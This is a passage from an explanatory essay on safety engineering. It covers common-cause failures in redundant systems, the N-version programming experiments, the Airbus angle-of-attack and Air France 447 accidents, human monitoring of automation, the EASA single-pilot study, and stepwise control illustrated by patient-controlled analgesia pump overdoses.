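Going from three channels to five reduces the failures only from 53 to 50, because a shared cause disables five channels as easily as three. Reducing the shared portion to 1% prevents far more failures. Designers who already have three channels should therefore usually look for what those channels have in common before adding a fourth.

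Redundant parts may fail together because of something outside the equipment. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash, and the engines restarted only after the plane had descended out of the cloud. Mechanics can also cause a common failure by repeating the same mistake on separate parts. Dulac and colleagues mention an L-1011 from Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off each engine's oil plugs.

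### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Copies of a program contain the same errors, so voting among them can't correct those errors. The first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, showed this. According to Downer, the guidance software produced a number too large for the system to handle, and the computer shut down and handed control to its identical backup. The backup had the same problem and shut down milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up 39 seconds into its flight.

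One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system takes a vote among their outputs. The method had attracted wide interest by the 1980s, and some advocates suggested that each version would need less testing. They assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs, nine written by students at the University of Virginia and eighteen by students at the University of California, Irvine. All the students worked from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the task with each other and answered their questions by email. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove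 the same errors from every program.

The researchers then ran all the programs on a million further cases and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests. Each case required 241 results, and a program failed the case if any of them was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of these, eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, at the individual rates Knight and Leveson measured, there would have been only about 127 such cases. The difference was much too large to be chance, so they rejected the assumption of independence for this task.

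Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Four programmers, for example, compared two angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program, and shared failures occurred between the two universities as well as within them. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

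Voting still reduced failures. In a later comparison, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 700 per million for a single program and 40 per million for groups of three, a roughly 18-fold reduction. The standard calculation, which assumes that programs fail independently, would have given about 1 per million for the groups.

### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest objections came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the task was small, the testing inadequate and the student programmers' working methods too casual. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. They also cited their own study, in which six programs contained few identical faults.

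Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that the UCLA study counted faults but did not measure how often programs failed on the same input. This matters because unrelated faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cite a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used methods close to UCLA's and found, as their own experiment had, that failures were not independent. The average failure rate in the NASA study was 6,000 per million for a single program and 200 per million for a group of three, so voting again helped considerably.

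The NASA study's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains why experience with hardware is a poor guide to software redundancy. Hardware parts that wear out tend to fail at different times, but a design fault in software is present from the start, and whether two versions fail together depends on which inputs expose their faults.

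Knight and Leveson underrated one of their critics' arguments. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, objected to counting it as a system failure when two programs gave different wrong answers, because the voter would find no majority and would choose neither. Knight and Leveson responded that a system that gives no answer when it should has also failed. That is true of an aircraft in the middle of an automatic landing, but a railway signal can turn red when the voter finds no majority, so Joseph's distinction is useful there.

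The dispute also showed that designers have to make the versions more alike if they want to compare them more closely. A voter can compare programs only if they produce comparable results, often at intermediate stages too. The UCLA specification therefore prescribed many of the algorithms and intermediate values, which left the programmers less room to differ.

Knight and Leveson tested small programs that students had written for one task. They said that the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not claim that the method was useless. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again because language models can now produce the programs cheaply. But AI models can share errors too, so the versions they write may not be independent.

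### Making the channels different

A manufacturer can require separate teams to use different processors, programming languages or methods, rather than hope that their designs will differ. Downer finds that such diversity improves safety over identical copies, though by less than full independence would. Engineers with similar training tend to reach similar solutions when they are given similar descriptions of a problem. They may also share assumptions about what conditions are normal. If every engine on an aircraft can withstand a four-pound bird, a twenty-pound swan will stress all of them, however different their designs.

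Different inputs can help more than different designs. An aircraft can measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite navigation, which have mostly different weaknesses. These instruments can still fail together, because heavy vibration or moisture can damage any of them. A person can also serve as another channel, with different weaknesses from the instruments.

Dissimilar channels still share any error in their requirements, and the ATSB notes that for all but the simplest systems, nobody can guarantee that the requirements are entirely correct. Airliner manufacturers use redundancy and dissimilar designs partly to limit the damage from errors in the requirements. The two accidents described next, on Airbus aircraft in late 2008, each involved three angle-of-attack sensors and show different ways this protection can fail.

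### Two frozen sensors that agreed

On November 27, 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The airline was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, and the crew was checking its systems in flight.

Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, although the procedure required it. According to *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), an account by two of the French investigators, water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the cruise. Both stuck at the same value, while the third still worked.

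The crew wanted to demonstrate the software that keeps the A320 from flying too slowly and stalling. At about 4,000 feet they reduced thrust and waited for it to act. But the frozen sensors had disabled this protection and made the display show the wrong speeds for when it would begin. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official report, the crew did not know that the sensors were blocked.

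The third sensor eventually triggered the stall warning. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose, but the stabilizer had moved to its full nose-up position while the aircraft slowed. The flight controls then switched to a more basic mode without automatic trim. The captain did not trim by hand, the nose rose past 50 degrees, and he lost control.

Comparing the two frozen sensors would not have revealed a fault, because they agreed. Airbus had recognized a similar danger when it designed the A330 and A340, which process the angle of attack differently from the A320. If two sensors on those aircraft gave similar wrong values, the computers would reject the correct one. According to the ATSB, Airbus considered two simultaneous failures extremely improbable, but a single careless rinse caused them on the XL Airways aircraft.

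The crew also contributed by attempting the flight without training for it and improvising the test at a low altitude, where they had little room to recover. Anyone performing this test relies on the software to intervene, so a fault that disables it without warning is especially dangerous.

### Qantas 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

Seven weeks earlier, on October 7, 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down while cruising at 37,000 feet. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. The ATSB reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew members were injured, and that twelve people were seriously injured.

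The aircraft had three units that supplied the flight control computers with data on its speed, position and angle of attack. One had started sending brief false values, or spikes, probably because it attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The other two units worked normally throughout the flight.

For the angle of attack, Airbus's computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with sensor 3 as a check, instead of the median of all three. Sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can both be off by a similar amount and outvote the left one, even if its reading is more accurate. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

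Airbus's simulations reproduced the first dive with this sequence:

1. Sensor 1's reading spikes. The computers hold the last good value, 2.3 degrees.
2. The spike ends in less than a second, too soon for the computers to reject the unit.
3. A second spike is present when the 1.2 seconds run out. For one sample, the computers average sensors 1 and 2 without checking them against the median. The readings are 50.6 and 2.3 degrees, so the result is about 26.
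4. The software treats this as an approaching stall and moves the elevator 10 degrees to lower the nose. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' commands have no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

The monitor channel detected a problem because the two channels had sampled the spike at slightly different times. The first computer gave up control of the elevator, and another took over. But all three primary computers processed the angle of attack in the same way, so changing computers could not correct the error in their shared logic. Less than three minutes later, another series of spikes caused a second, milder dive with a different computer in control.

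The accident was the only known one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the limit for a hazardous event. ATSB considered a worse outcome very unlikely, partly because the software would not have commanded such a dive close to the ground. Airbus has since redesigned the logic so that, according to ATSB, false data from any one unit can no longer affect it.

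The design reviews and tests in the early 1990s had missed this flaw. They covered single spikes, steady errors and gradual drifts, which the software handled well, but nobody had fully considered the effect of frequent spikes from one unit.

### Complexity, false confidence and the safety record

Downer argues that redundancy makes a system harder to understand. Extra channels need equipment to compare them, identify the faulty one and switch it off. That equipment must work at least as reliably as the function it protects, and duplicating it would require another device to manage the duplicates. He quotes a 1993 report to the FAA on the core mechanisms of such systems: "they just have to work correctly". The flaw in the Qantas aircraft was in logic of this kind, which Airbus had added to handle bad data.

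Extra parts can also fail in ways that destroy the others. Downer imagines a very unreliable aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft, either to an explosion or because every engine stops, is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. With four, losing all power is much less likely, but twice as many engines can explode. Boeing used a similar argument, with very different probabilities, for giving the 777 two engines.

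Dulac and colleagues add that redundancy can encourage people to take risks. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in cold weather in 1986 partly because each joint in its booster rockets had a second O-ring seal. When the first seal failed, the second failed too. A backup that is likely to fail when the first part does makes a doubtful decision look safe without making it much safer.

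According to Communications of the ACM, however, fly-by-wire control systems had not caused any deaths in over a quarter century of operation. That claim depends on what counts as a cause. The XL Airways A320 was fly-by-wire, and its stall protection did not work when the crew relied on it, though the rinsing and the improvised test also contributed to the crash. The record is still very good for systems that control so many aircraft, but it is unclear how much of it is due to redundancy, because the aircraft also benefited from careful development, testing and pilot training.

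Downer says that critics rarely object to redundancy itself, only to how engineers and regulators use it in their calculations. Knight and Leveson's figures support this view, since voting reduced failures a great deal but by much less than the calculation predicted. They would not have made multiple program versions their first choice for safety, and they asked whether spending the money on better testing or mathematical proofs would achieve more. At the time of their reply, they knew of only one university experiment that had compared the method with alternatives. It found that extensive testing was also unlikely to catch the faults that made several programs fail together.

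## The human as a backup for the automation

How much protection a person adds by watching the automation depends on how often they miss the particular errors the machine makes. Designers often count the person as another independent channel, but the person's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much protection they add.

### The chance that both fail

An error gets through if the machine makes it and the person misses it:

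P(both fail) = P(machine errs) × P(person misses the error, given that the machine erred)

Suppose a machine is wrong in 2% of cases, and a person doing the same task alone misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the person also misses 10% of the machine's errors, and both fail in 0.2% of cases (0.02 × 0.10). If the person instead misses half of the machine's errors, both fail in 1% of cases (0.02 × 0.5).

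In 10,000 cases the machine makes 200 errors. A person whose errors were independent of the machine's would let 20 of them through, while a person who tends to miss the same cases as the machine lets through 100. The second person still halves the number of errors, but a designer who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of five.

This can happen even if the person pays full attention. Suppose 4% of cases are hard, and all of the machine's errors fall among them. The person misses half of the hard cases and about 8% of the rest, or about 10% overall. A test on an ordinary mix of cases would show that 10% miss rate, yet the person would miss half of the machine's errors. Knight and Leveson's student programs failed together partly for the same reason.

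A person can also add errors by overruling a machine that is right. If the second person overrules 1% of the 9,800 correct answers, they add 98 errors, which almost cancels the benefit of the 100 they caught.

Engineers can measure the machine's error rate in tests, but they often have to assume how people will respond. Boeing's three-second estimate for MCAS was one such assumption. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues report in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that regulators asked two standards committees to address the problem after the 737 MAX accidents. The industry still had no well-established guidance for checking such assumptions.

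### Why people miss the machine's errors

The simplest reason a human may not be an independent backup is that the human and the automation use the same data. If a pilot's airspeed display and the autopilot rely on the same faulty sensor, the pilot has no independent check on the airspeed. False GPS signals are another example. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) explain in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that a wrong value within the normal range sets off no alarm, so the crew can find it only through their training, experience and alertness.

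Someone who has seen an aid give thousands of correct answers expects the next one to be correct. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output, or the lack of one, instead of checking for oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that this bias can cause errors of omission, when the automation gives no alert, and errors of commission, when it gives a wrong instruction.

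Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the effect in 1999, using students who performed a simulated flying task while watching a set of gauges. Some students had a usually reliable computer aid that pointed out important events. The others had no aid and caught 97% of the events. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it caught only 59%, although the gauges showed the event just as clearly. An estimate based on the unaided group would therefore have put the human backup's miss rate at 3%, when it was 41% for events the aid missed.

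Monitoring is also tiring when there is nothing else to do. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay on what designers of AI can learn from aviation, cites a classic experiment in which even highly motivated people had trouble watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Engineers who claim that people are bad monitors usually cite a report by the psychologist Paul Fitts, but Neogi and colleagues point out that Fitts called people poor *passive* monitors. A pilot flying by hand also monitors the aircraft, but gets feedback from every movement of the controls.

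In *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation*, Wang asks designers to find out which failures a pilot detects better as a passive monitor and which as an active controller. He bases the question on a 1980 NASA report by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. Active control won't be better for every failure, because hand flying takes attention away from other instruments.

Automation can hide a problem as it grows, which weakens the feedback to the human operator. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine during cruise. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust, so the captain did not realize how close the plane was to rolling over. The plane fell 30,000 feet before he regained control.

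### Bainbridge's ironies

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem with using people as a backup for automation. Designers automate a task because they consider people slow or unreliable. They then leave people the hardest work, which is to do whatever the designers could not automate and to take over when the automation fails.

She argues that the operator has to monitor a machine that does the job better than they do, often without any way to check its decisions in real time. Because the machine does the routine work, the operator gets less practice, and both their manual skill and their ability to diagnose problems decline. When the operator has to take over, something unusual has happened, so the task requires more skill than ordinary operation did. The operator also has to work out what is going on, since they were not controlling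 the process beforehand.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators of a system that rarely fails get almost no practice dealing with its failures.

Better automation lowers the machine's error rate but can raise the share of errors that the person misses. Suppose an upgrade cuts the machine's errors from 2% to 0.5% of cases, and the person, who now encounters errors a quarter as often, misses 80% of them instead of 50%. The share of cases with an undetected error falls from 1% to 0.4%. The upgrade is still worthwhile, but it cuts undetected errors by a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of 4 for the machine's own errors.

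Airlines try to preserve these skills by giving crews faults to handle in simulators. How well this works depends on what the crews practice. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on a stall, a wind shear and an engine failure, both in the familiar form used in training and as a surprise. The pilots handled the familiar versions well, but their responses varied much more when the same events came unexpectedly, and some had difficulty.

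### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the failure began with the aircraft's Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that the computers can calculate airspeed. The aircraft had several probes so it could tolerate losing one, but ice crystals probably blocked more than one at almost the same time.

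The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. The two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet, at night, in cloud and light turbulence. The copilot at the controls, in the right seat, had 2,936 flight hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The other had 6,547.

The speed on the left display suddenly fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the standby display followed. Because the speeds were inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. The pilots now had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed readings.

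| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The right-seat copilot takes control. The aircraft rolls right, and he also pulls the nose up. |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. The nose is rising toward 11 degrees. |
| 31 s | The left speed display recovers and shows 223 knots. |
| 44 s | The nose is down to about 6 degrees, and the roll is under control. |
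| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins. The copilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up again. |
| 1 min 32 s | The other copilot takes control, but the first takes it back almost immediately. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end. |

The other copilot noticed the climb early and asked his colleague several times to descend. His colleague lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 44 seconds the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees and the aircraft had not yet stalled. It then climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. As it descended, the angle of attack rose past 40 degrees.

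The three airspeed displays agreed again about a minute after the disconnection. The original fault had cleared, but the aircraft was now entering a stall that the crew never recognized.

The stall warning made this harder. The stall was getting worse, but the warning stopped after 54 seconds because the computers no longer had valid readings to calculate it from. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. To the crew, it could look as if lowering the nose had caused the stall.

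All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season. Their listed stall exercises were from earlier training, mostly on the smaller A320. Long-haul flights gave them little chance to practice flying by hand. The more experienced copilot had flown 204 hours in the previous six months but made only nine landings.

BEA lists both the loss of the airspeed readings and the crew's responses among the causes. The pilot's inputs destabilized the flight path, and the crew did not connect the lost readings with the correct procedure or diagnose the stall. BEA's 41 recommendations include changes to training and cockpit design. The handover did not make the crash inevitable, because a crew that kept the nose and thrust near their cruise settings could have waited for the readings to return. But it gave the pilots control when they had poor information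 and little recent practice, and the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds later.

### Two pilots as two channels

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can check the other. If both monitor the automation, the formula gains a third factor, the chance that the second pilot misses an automation error that the first pilot missed. In the earlier example, the machine errs in 2% of cases and the first person misses half of those errors, so 1% of cases end in an undetected error. If a second person misses half of the remaining errors, the figure falls to 0.5%. If the second person relies on the first and misses 80% of them, it falls only to 0.8%.

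In 2000, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Merrick Rosenblatt compared teams of two students with students working alone. The teams were as likely as the individuals to miss events that the automated aid had left out and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias reduced how often participants followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed events. Airline crews have far more training in checking each other, so the result may overstate the problem for them.

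Rank may also keep a junior pilot from correcting a senior one. At Tenerife in 1977, junior crew members on a KLM Boeing 747 were reluctant to challenge their captain, which contributed to the deadliest accident in aviation history. Airlines later introduced crew resource management, which trains pilots to share tasks, speak up and question decisions.

A second pilot is good at noticing when a colleague becomes ill. In a 1971 experiment cited by Rutten and colleagues, one pilot pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and the other took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, or 90 seconds on average. That is quick enough for most of a cruise flight but would be too slow in an emergency like Air France 447.

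Fatigue can affect both pilots at once. In an October 2026 survey of about 7,200 European airline pilots (Brémont, 2026, *Fatigue des pilotes européens, l'alerte des cockpits*), nearly 77% reported at least one microsleep, a brief, involuntary lapse into sleep, in the cockpit during the previous four weeks (Walsh, 2026, *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*). The survey came from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. Even so, it suggests that a human backup can fail without anyone noticing, like the untested spare part in the previous section.

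### The European study of flying with one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, which would reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) and commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether it could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

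The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then compared how one pilot and two pilots would deal with about two dozen situations, such as an engine failure, a fuel leak or a medical emergency.

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on what happens when a pilot has to help soon after waking. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. Five crews arrived at an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany, at 3:00 a.m. Each first officer began a rest period at 6:30 while the captain flew alone.

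For three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, and the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the planned two and a half hours and faced the same emergency 40 minutes afterward.

The two groups took similar times to deal with the fire. But one of the three pilots woken early did not feel fit to act, so his captain carried out the actions alone, with more effort. The researchers had planned to test ten crews in both conditions but had trouble recruiting them. With three crews in one group and two in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

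Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch's *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (2025) describes the second experiment, which took place in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In a medical emergency, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the error only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Pilots who called their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited.

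In their final report, Rutten and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. They had three main concerns:

- **Incapacitation.** No available device recognized a sick or drowsy pilot as well as a colleague does. A flight attendant looking in every 15 minutes could notice a collapse too late.
- **Sleep inertia.** The second pilot might be needed long before they were fully awake. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has only about 15 to 30 seconds in which to put on an oxygen mask.
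- **Cross-checking.** Software might check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no replacement for a colleague's check of the rest.

Healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average, and a pilot flying alone can't leave the controls.

The conclusion applies to current cockpits. The researchers could not estimate how well some of the planned systems would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details. Current rules allow one pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, so the comparison is not always with two alert pilots.

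Airbus had argued that new tools would let crews organize their time in the cockpit better, according to The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*. Christian Scherer, then head of its commercial aircraft business, called flights with one pilot technologically feasible. In remarks quoted in AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative*, he added that a cockpit designed for one pilot might as well have none. This view is reasonable because the aircraft has to be able to land by itself if its only pilot collapses.

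AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that pilots' groups welcomed EASA's decision to delay new rules. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, holds that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for a missing one. IFALPA has an interest in keeping pilots' jobs, just as manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots.

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the pilots' alertness. Manufacturers would have to prove its benefits on flights with two pilots before the agency considers removing one. Those flights would provide evidence of how well the equipment works while a second pilot is still there to catch its failures.

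In September 2026 the US FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets, a change affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The reasons included fatal accidents and widespread violations of the exemption's conditions (*FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets*, 2026). Because many operators broke the conditions, the accidents are weak evidence about single-pilot flying under proper supervision.

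### When people rescue a flight

The formula treats the person as a filter for the machine's errors, but people can also deal with situations that nobody designed the machine for. In 1989, for example, a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the control surfaces and had no procedure for this. They steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

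In January 2009 a US Airways A320 hit a flock of geese and lost power in both engines shortly after takeoff from New York. Its pilots, Chesley Sullenberger and Jeffrey Skiles, landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone survived (Fortune, 2022). Pilots' organizations often cite this as an argument for two pilots, since one could fly while the other tried to restart the engines.

Pilots also make such rescues in less famous cases. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions contributed to 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. Pilots therefore had to work out their own response to a malfunction in roughly a quarter of all the incidents.

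These figures don't measure how often a human backup succeeds, because the analysis included only successes. A fair comparison would also have to include flights on which pilots failed to correct a problem or caused one. Neogi and colleagues point out that researchers know much more about how people fail than about how they keep ordinary flights safe. That makes it hard to predict what an aircraft would lose if it had fewer pilots, or if the pilots had less to do.

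Some specialists have proposed reversing the roles, so that people do the work and computers monitor them. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) already does this by warning pilots of possible collisions. A computer doesn't get bored or lose practice, and the pilots stay familiar with the state of the aircraft. But the computer can detect only the kinds of error its designers specified, and a busy pilot may still ignore its warning.

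## Incremental control: splitting a hazardous action into steps

Incremental control limits how much a system does before a person next checks it, which partly determines whether a human backup catches an error in time.

The table below compares Leveson's example of arming, aiming and firing a weapon with how pilots change course using a flight management computer. The computer stores the route as a series of waypoints (named positions) and guides the autopilot from one to the next. To change course, a pilot enters a new waypoint, previews the proposed route on a map and presses a key to execute it.

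| Part | Arm, aim, fire | Enter, preview, execute |
|---|---|---|
| Limited step | Arming makes the weapon able to fire but does not fire it | Typing a waypoint changes a draft, not the aircraft's course |
| Feedback | The operator sees what the weapon is pointing at | The map shows the draft route as a dashed line |
| Chance to stop | Hold fire | Delete the draft |
| Compensating action | Disarm the weapon | Restore the old route and steer back to it |

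A pause between steps is useful only if the system can wait safely at that point. Leveson recommends arming a missile only near its target, so that it stays harmless for most of its flight. She also warns that a missing "armed" signal does not prove a weapon is unarmed, since a broken wire would also block the signal.

A smaller step can also put less at risk at any moment. Manufacturers used to make nitroglycerine in large batches that spent two hours in the reactor. A small continuous reactor cut this to two minutes, so it holds much less of the explosive if something goes wrong.

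### When a computer carries out the steps

Suppose a pilot orders a computer to arm, aim and fire a weapon, and a fault delays the arming by 20 seconds. If the computer executes the commands in order, it fires 20 seconds late. A target traveling at 300 meters per second will have moved six kilometers in that time, and another aircraft may be in its place.

The choice between Leveson's two remedies, reporting the delay or cancelling the sequence, depends on how long the reasons for the command remain valid. An order to lower the landing gear is usually still right half a minute later, so the computer can keep trying and show that it is doing so. An order to fire should expire, and the operator should then start again from the beginning, because the earlier checks are out of date too. For safety interlocks, Leveson similarly advises making sure the system is in a safe state before resuming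 after a stop.

A delay justifies interrupting the operator if their next action depends on the unfinished step, or if the delay is using up the time left to stop the hazardous action. The software can show other delays on a display that the operator reads when there is time.

The display also has to show which stage a command has reached. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) recommends acknowledging each action, showing its progress and reporting its completion. In an elevator, the button lights up, a panel shows the current floor, and a tone sounds when the car arrives. The lit button means only that the system has received the request, and an operator who mistakes that signal for completion will start the next step too soon.

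### The pain pump

After surgery, many patients use a patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump, which delivers a small dose of an opioid such as morphine into a vein when they press a button. Further presses then have no effect for a set time, called the lockout interval. The pump also limits the total dose over a longer period. Shneiderman gives typical lockouts of 6 to 10 minutes and limits on the total dose over one to four hours.

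A patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump relies on the patient for feedback between doses. *PCA by Proxy* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, 2005) explains that a sedated patient will not press the button, so the drug's own effect stops further doses. The pump's lockout gives each dose some time to work before the patient can receive another. When used as intended, the pump carries a lower risk of oversedation than larger, less frequent doses from a nurse.

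The pump can't remove a dose it has delivered. If the patient has had too much, staff have to compensate by stopping the pump, giving oxygen or injecting naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids.

A simple estimate shows how much of the drug an error can deliver before anyone notices:

dose before detection ≈ step size × number of steps in the detection time

Suppose a pump gives 2 mg per press with a six-minute lockout. If someone wrongly presses the button as often as the pump allows and a nurse notices after 30 minutes, the patient has received about five doses, or 10 mg, plus one more dose if the first press came at the very start. After two hours the total would reach 40 mg, but a limit of 30 mg in four hours stops the pump after 15 doses, a kind of limit that MCAS did not have on the sum of its steps.

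Halving the dose to 1 mg cuts the 30-minute total to 5 mg, but also halving the lockout, to three minutes, brings the total back to 10 mg. Smaller steps reduce the harm only if they aren't also more frequent, or if they help someone notice the error sooner.

### When someone else presses the button

The pump responds the same way no matter who presses the button. In one case in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's article, a doctor found a patient's boyfriend pressing it for her. Her blood oxygen saturation had dropped to 40%, far below normal, and she needed pure oxygen. In another case, nurses gave frequent doses over 48 hours to a 72-year-old woman who was barely conscious after cancer surgery. Her heart and breathing stopped, and she died several months later without regaining consciousness.

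Her pump had a limit of 6 mg per hour, which would have allowed 288 mg over those two days. An hourly limit restricts the rate but not the total, and a rate that suits a patient in severe pain can be too high for one who is asleep. In another case, a companion pressed the button seven times in four hours while an elderly man slept. Those seven presses slowed his breathing, although the six-minute lockout would have allowed 40.

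Most of these people meant to help. Of 15 reports of such errors in a national database, 12 involved family members, two involved a nurse and one involved a pharmacist. The problem persisted despite warnings. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Newsletter January 2019* (2019) describes a man who needed naloxone because his wife had been pressing the button while he slept.

A fault in the pump can have the same effect. Yi, Kang and Hwang (2013), in *Drug overdose due to malfunction of a patient-controlled analgesia machine*, traced an overdose to an electrical short that kept the button activated.

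Patients therefore have to understand the pump and press the button themselves, which rules out people with delirium or dementia, according to *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU*. Small children can't do this either, so hospitals sometimes authorize a nurse or parent to press for them. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* cites a review of 10,079 such children, in which 39 had serious events that required resuscitation and naloxone, and none died. Another person can evidently replace the patient's feedback, at least with proper training and monitoring, but a relative who only wants the patient to sleep well does not provide this check.

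### When the concentration is wrong

The pump delivers a volume of liquid, so it has to convert milligrams into milliliters using the concentration that a nurse has entered. If that number is wrong, so is every dose:

actual dose = intended dose × (true concentration / entered concentration)

A 19-year-old woman died after a cesarean section, probably because her morphine pump was programmed with the wrong drug concentration. Her doctor had ordered 2 mg of morphine per press, with a six-minute lockout and a limit of 30 mg in four hours. The usual cassette, with 1 mg per milliliter, was unavailable, so a nurse used one with 5 mg per milliliter. If the nurse entered the concentration as 1 instead of 5, each press delivered 10 mg instead of 2 mg.

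That evening another nurse found the patient snoring and could not wake her. The pump indicated that she had received 20 mg, and her vital signs seemed normal, so the nurse took no further action. Thirty minutes later the patient had no pulse. The volume missing from the cassette suggested that she had received between 100 and 115 mg.

The hospital had not kept the pump's record, so the explanation rests mainly on how well a factor of five fits the figures. According to the commentary in AHRQ PSNet's *PCA Overdose*, which concerns another death, investigators often can't establish exactly how an overdose happened.

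If the explanation is right, one wrong number caused three safeguards to fail, which makes this a common-cause failure. The small dose was five times too large, the 30 mg limit allowed 150 mg, and the display showed a fifth of the true amount. The patient's drowsiness did not depend on the number, but each press delivered so much that the patient stopped too late.

When the patient reached the ward, a nurse had checked the dose, lockout and limit, but not the concentration. She had no key to open the pump and read the label. Measuring how much liquid was gone and comparing it with the label would have given feedback that didn't depend on the number entered. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority recommends that two clinicians independently check the settings before use and at each refill.

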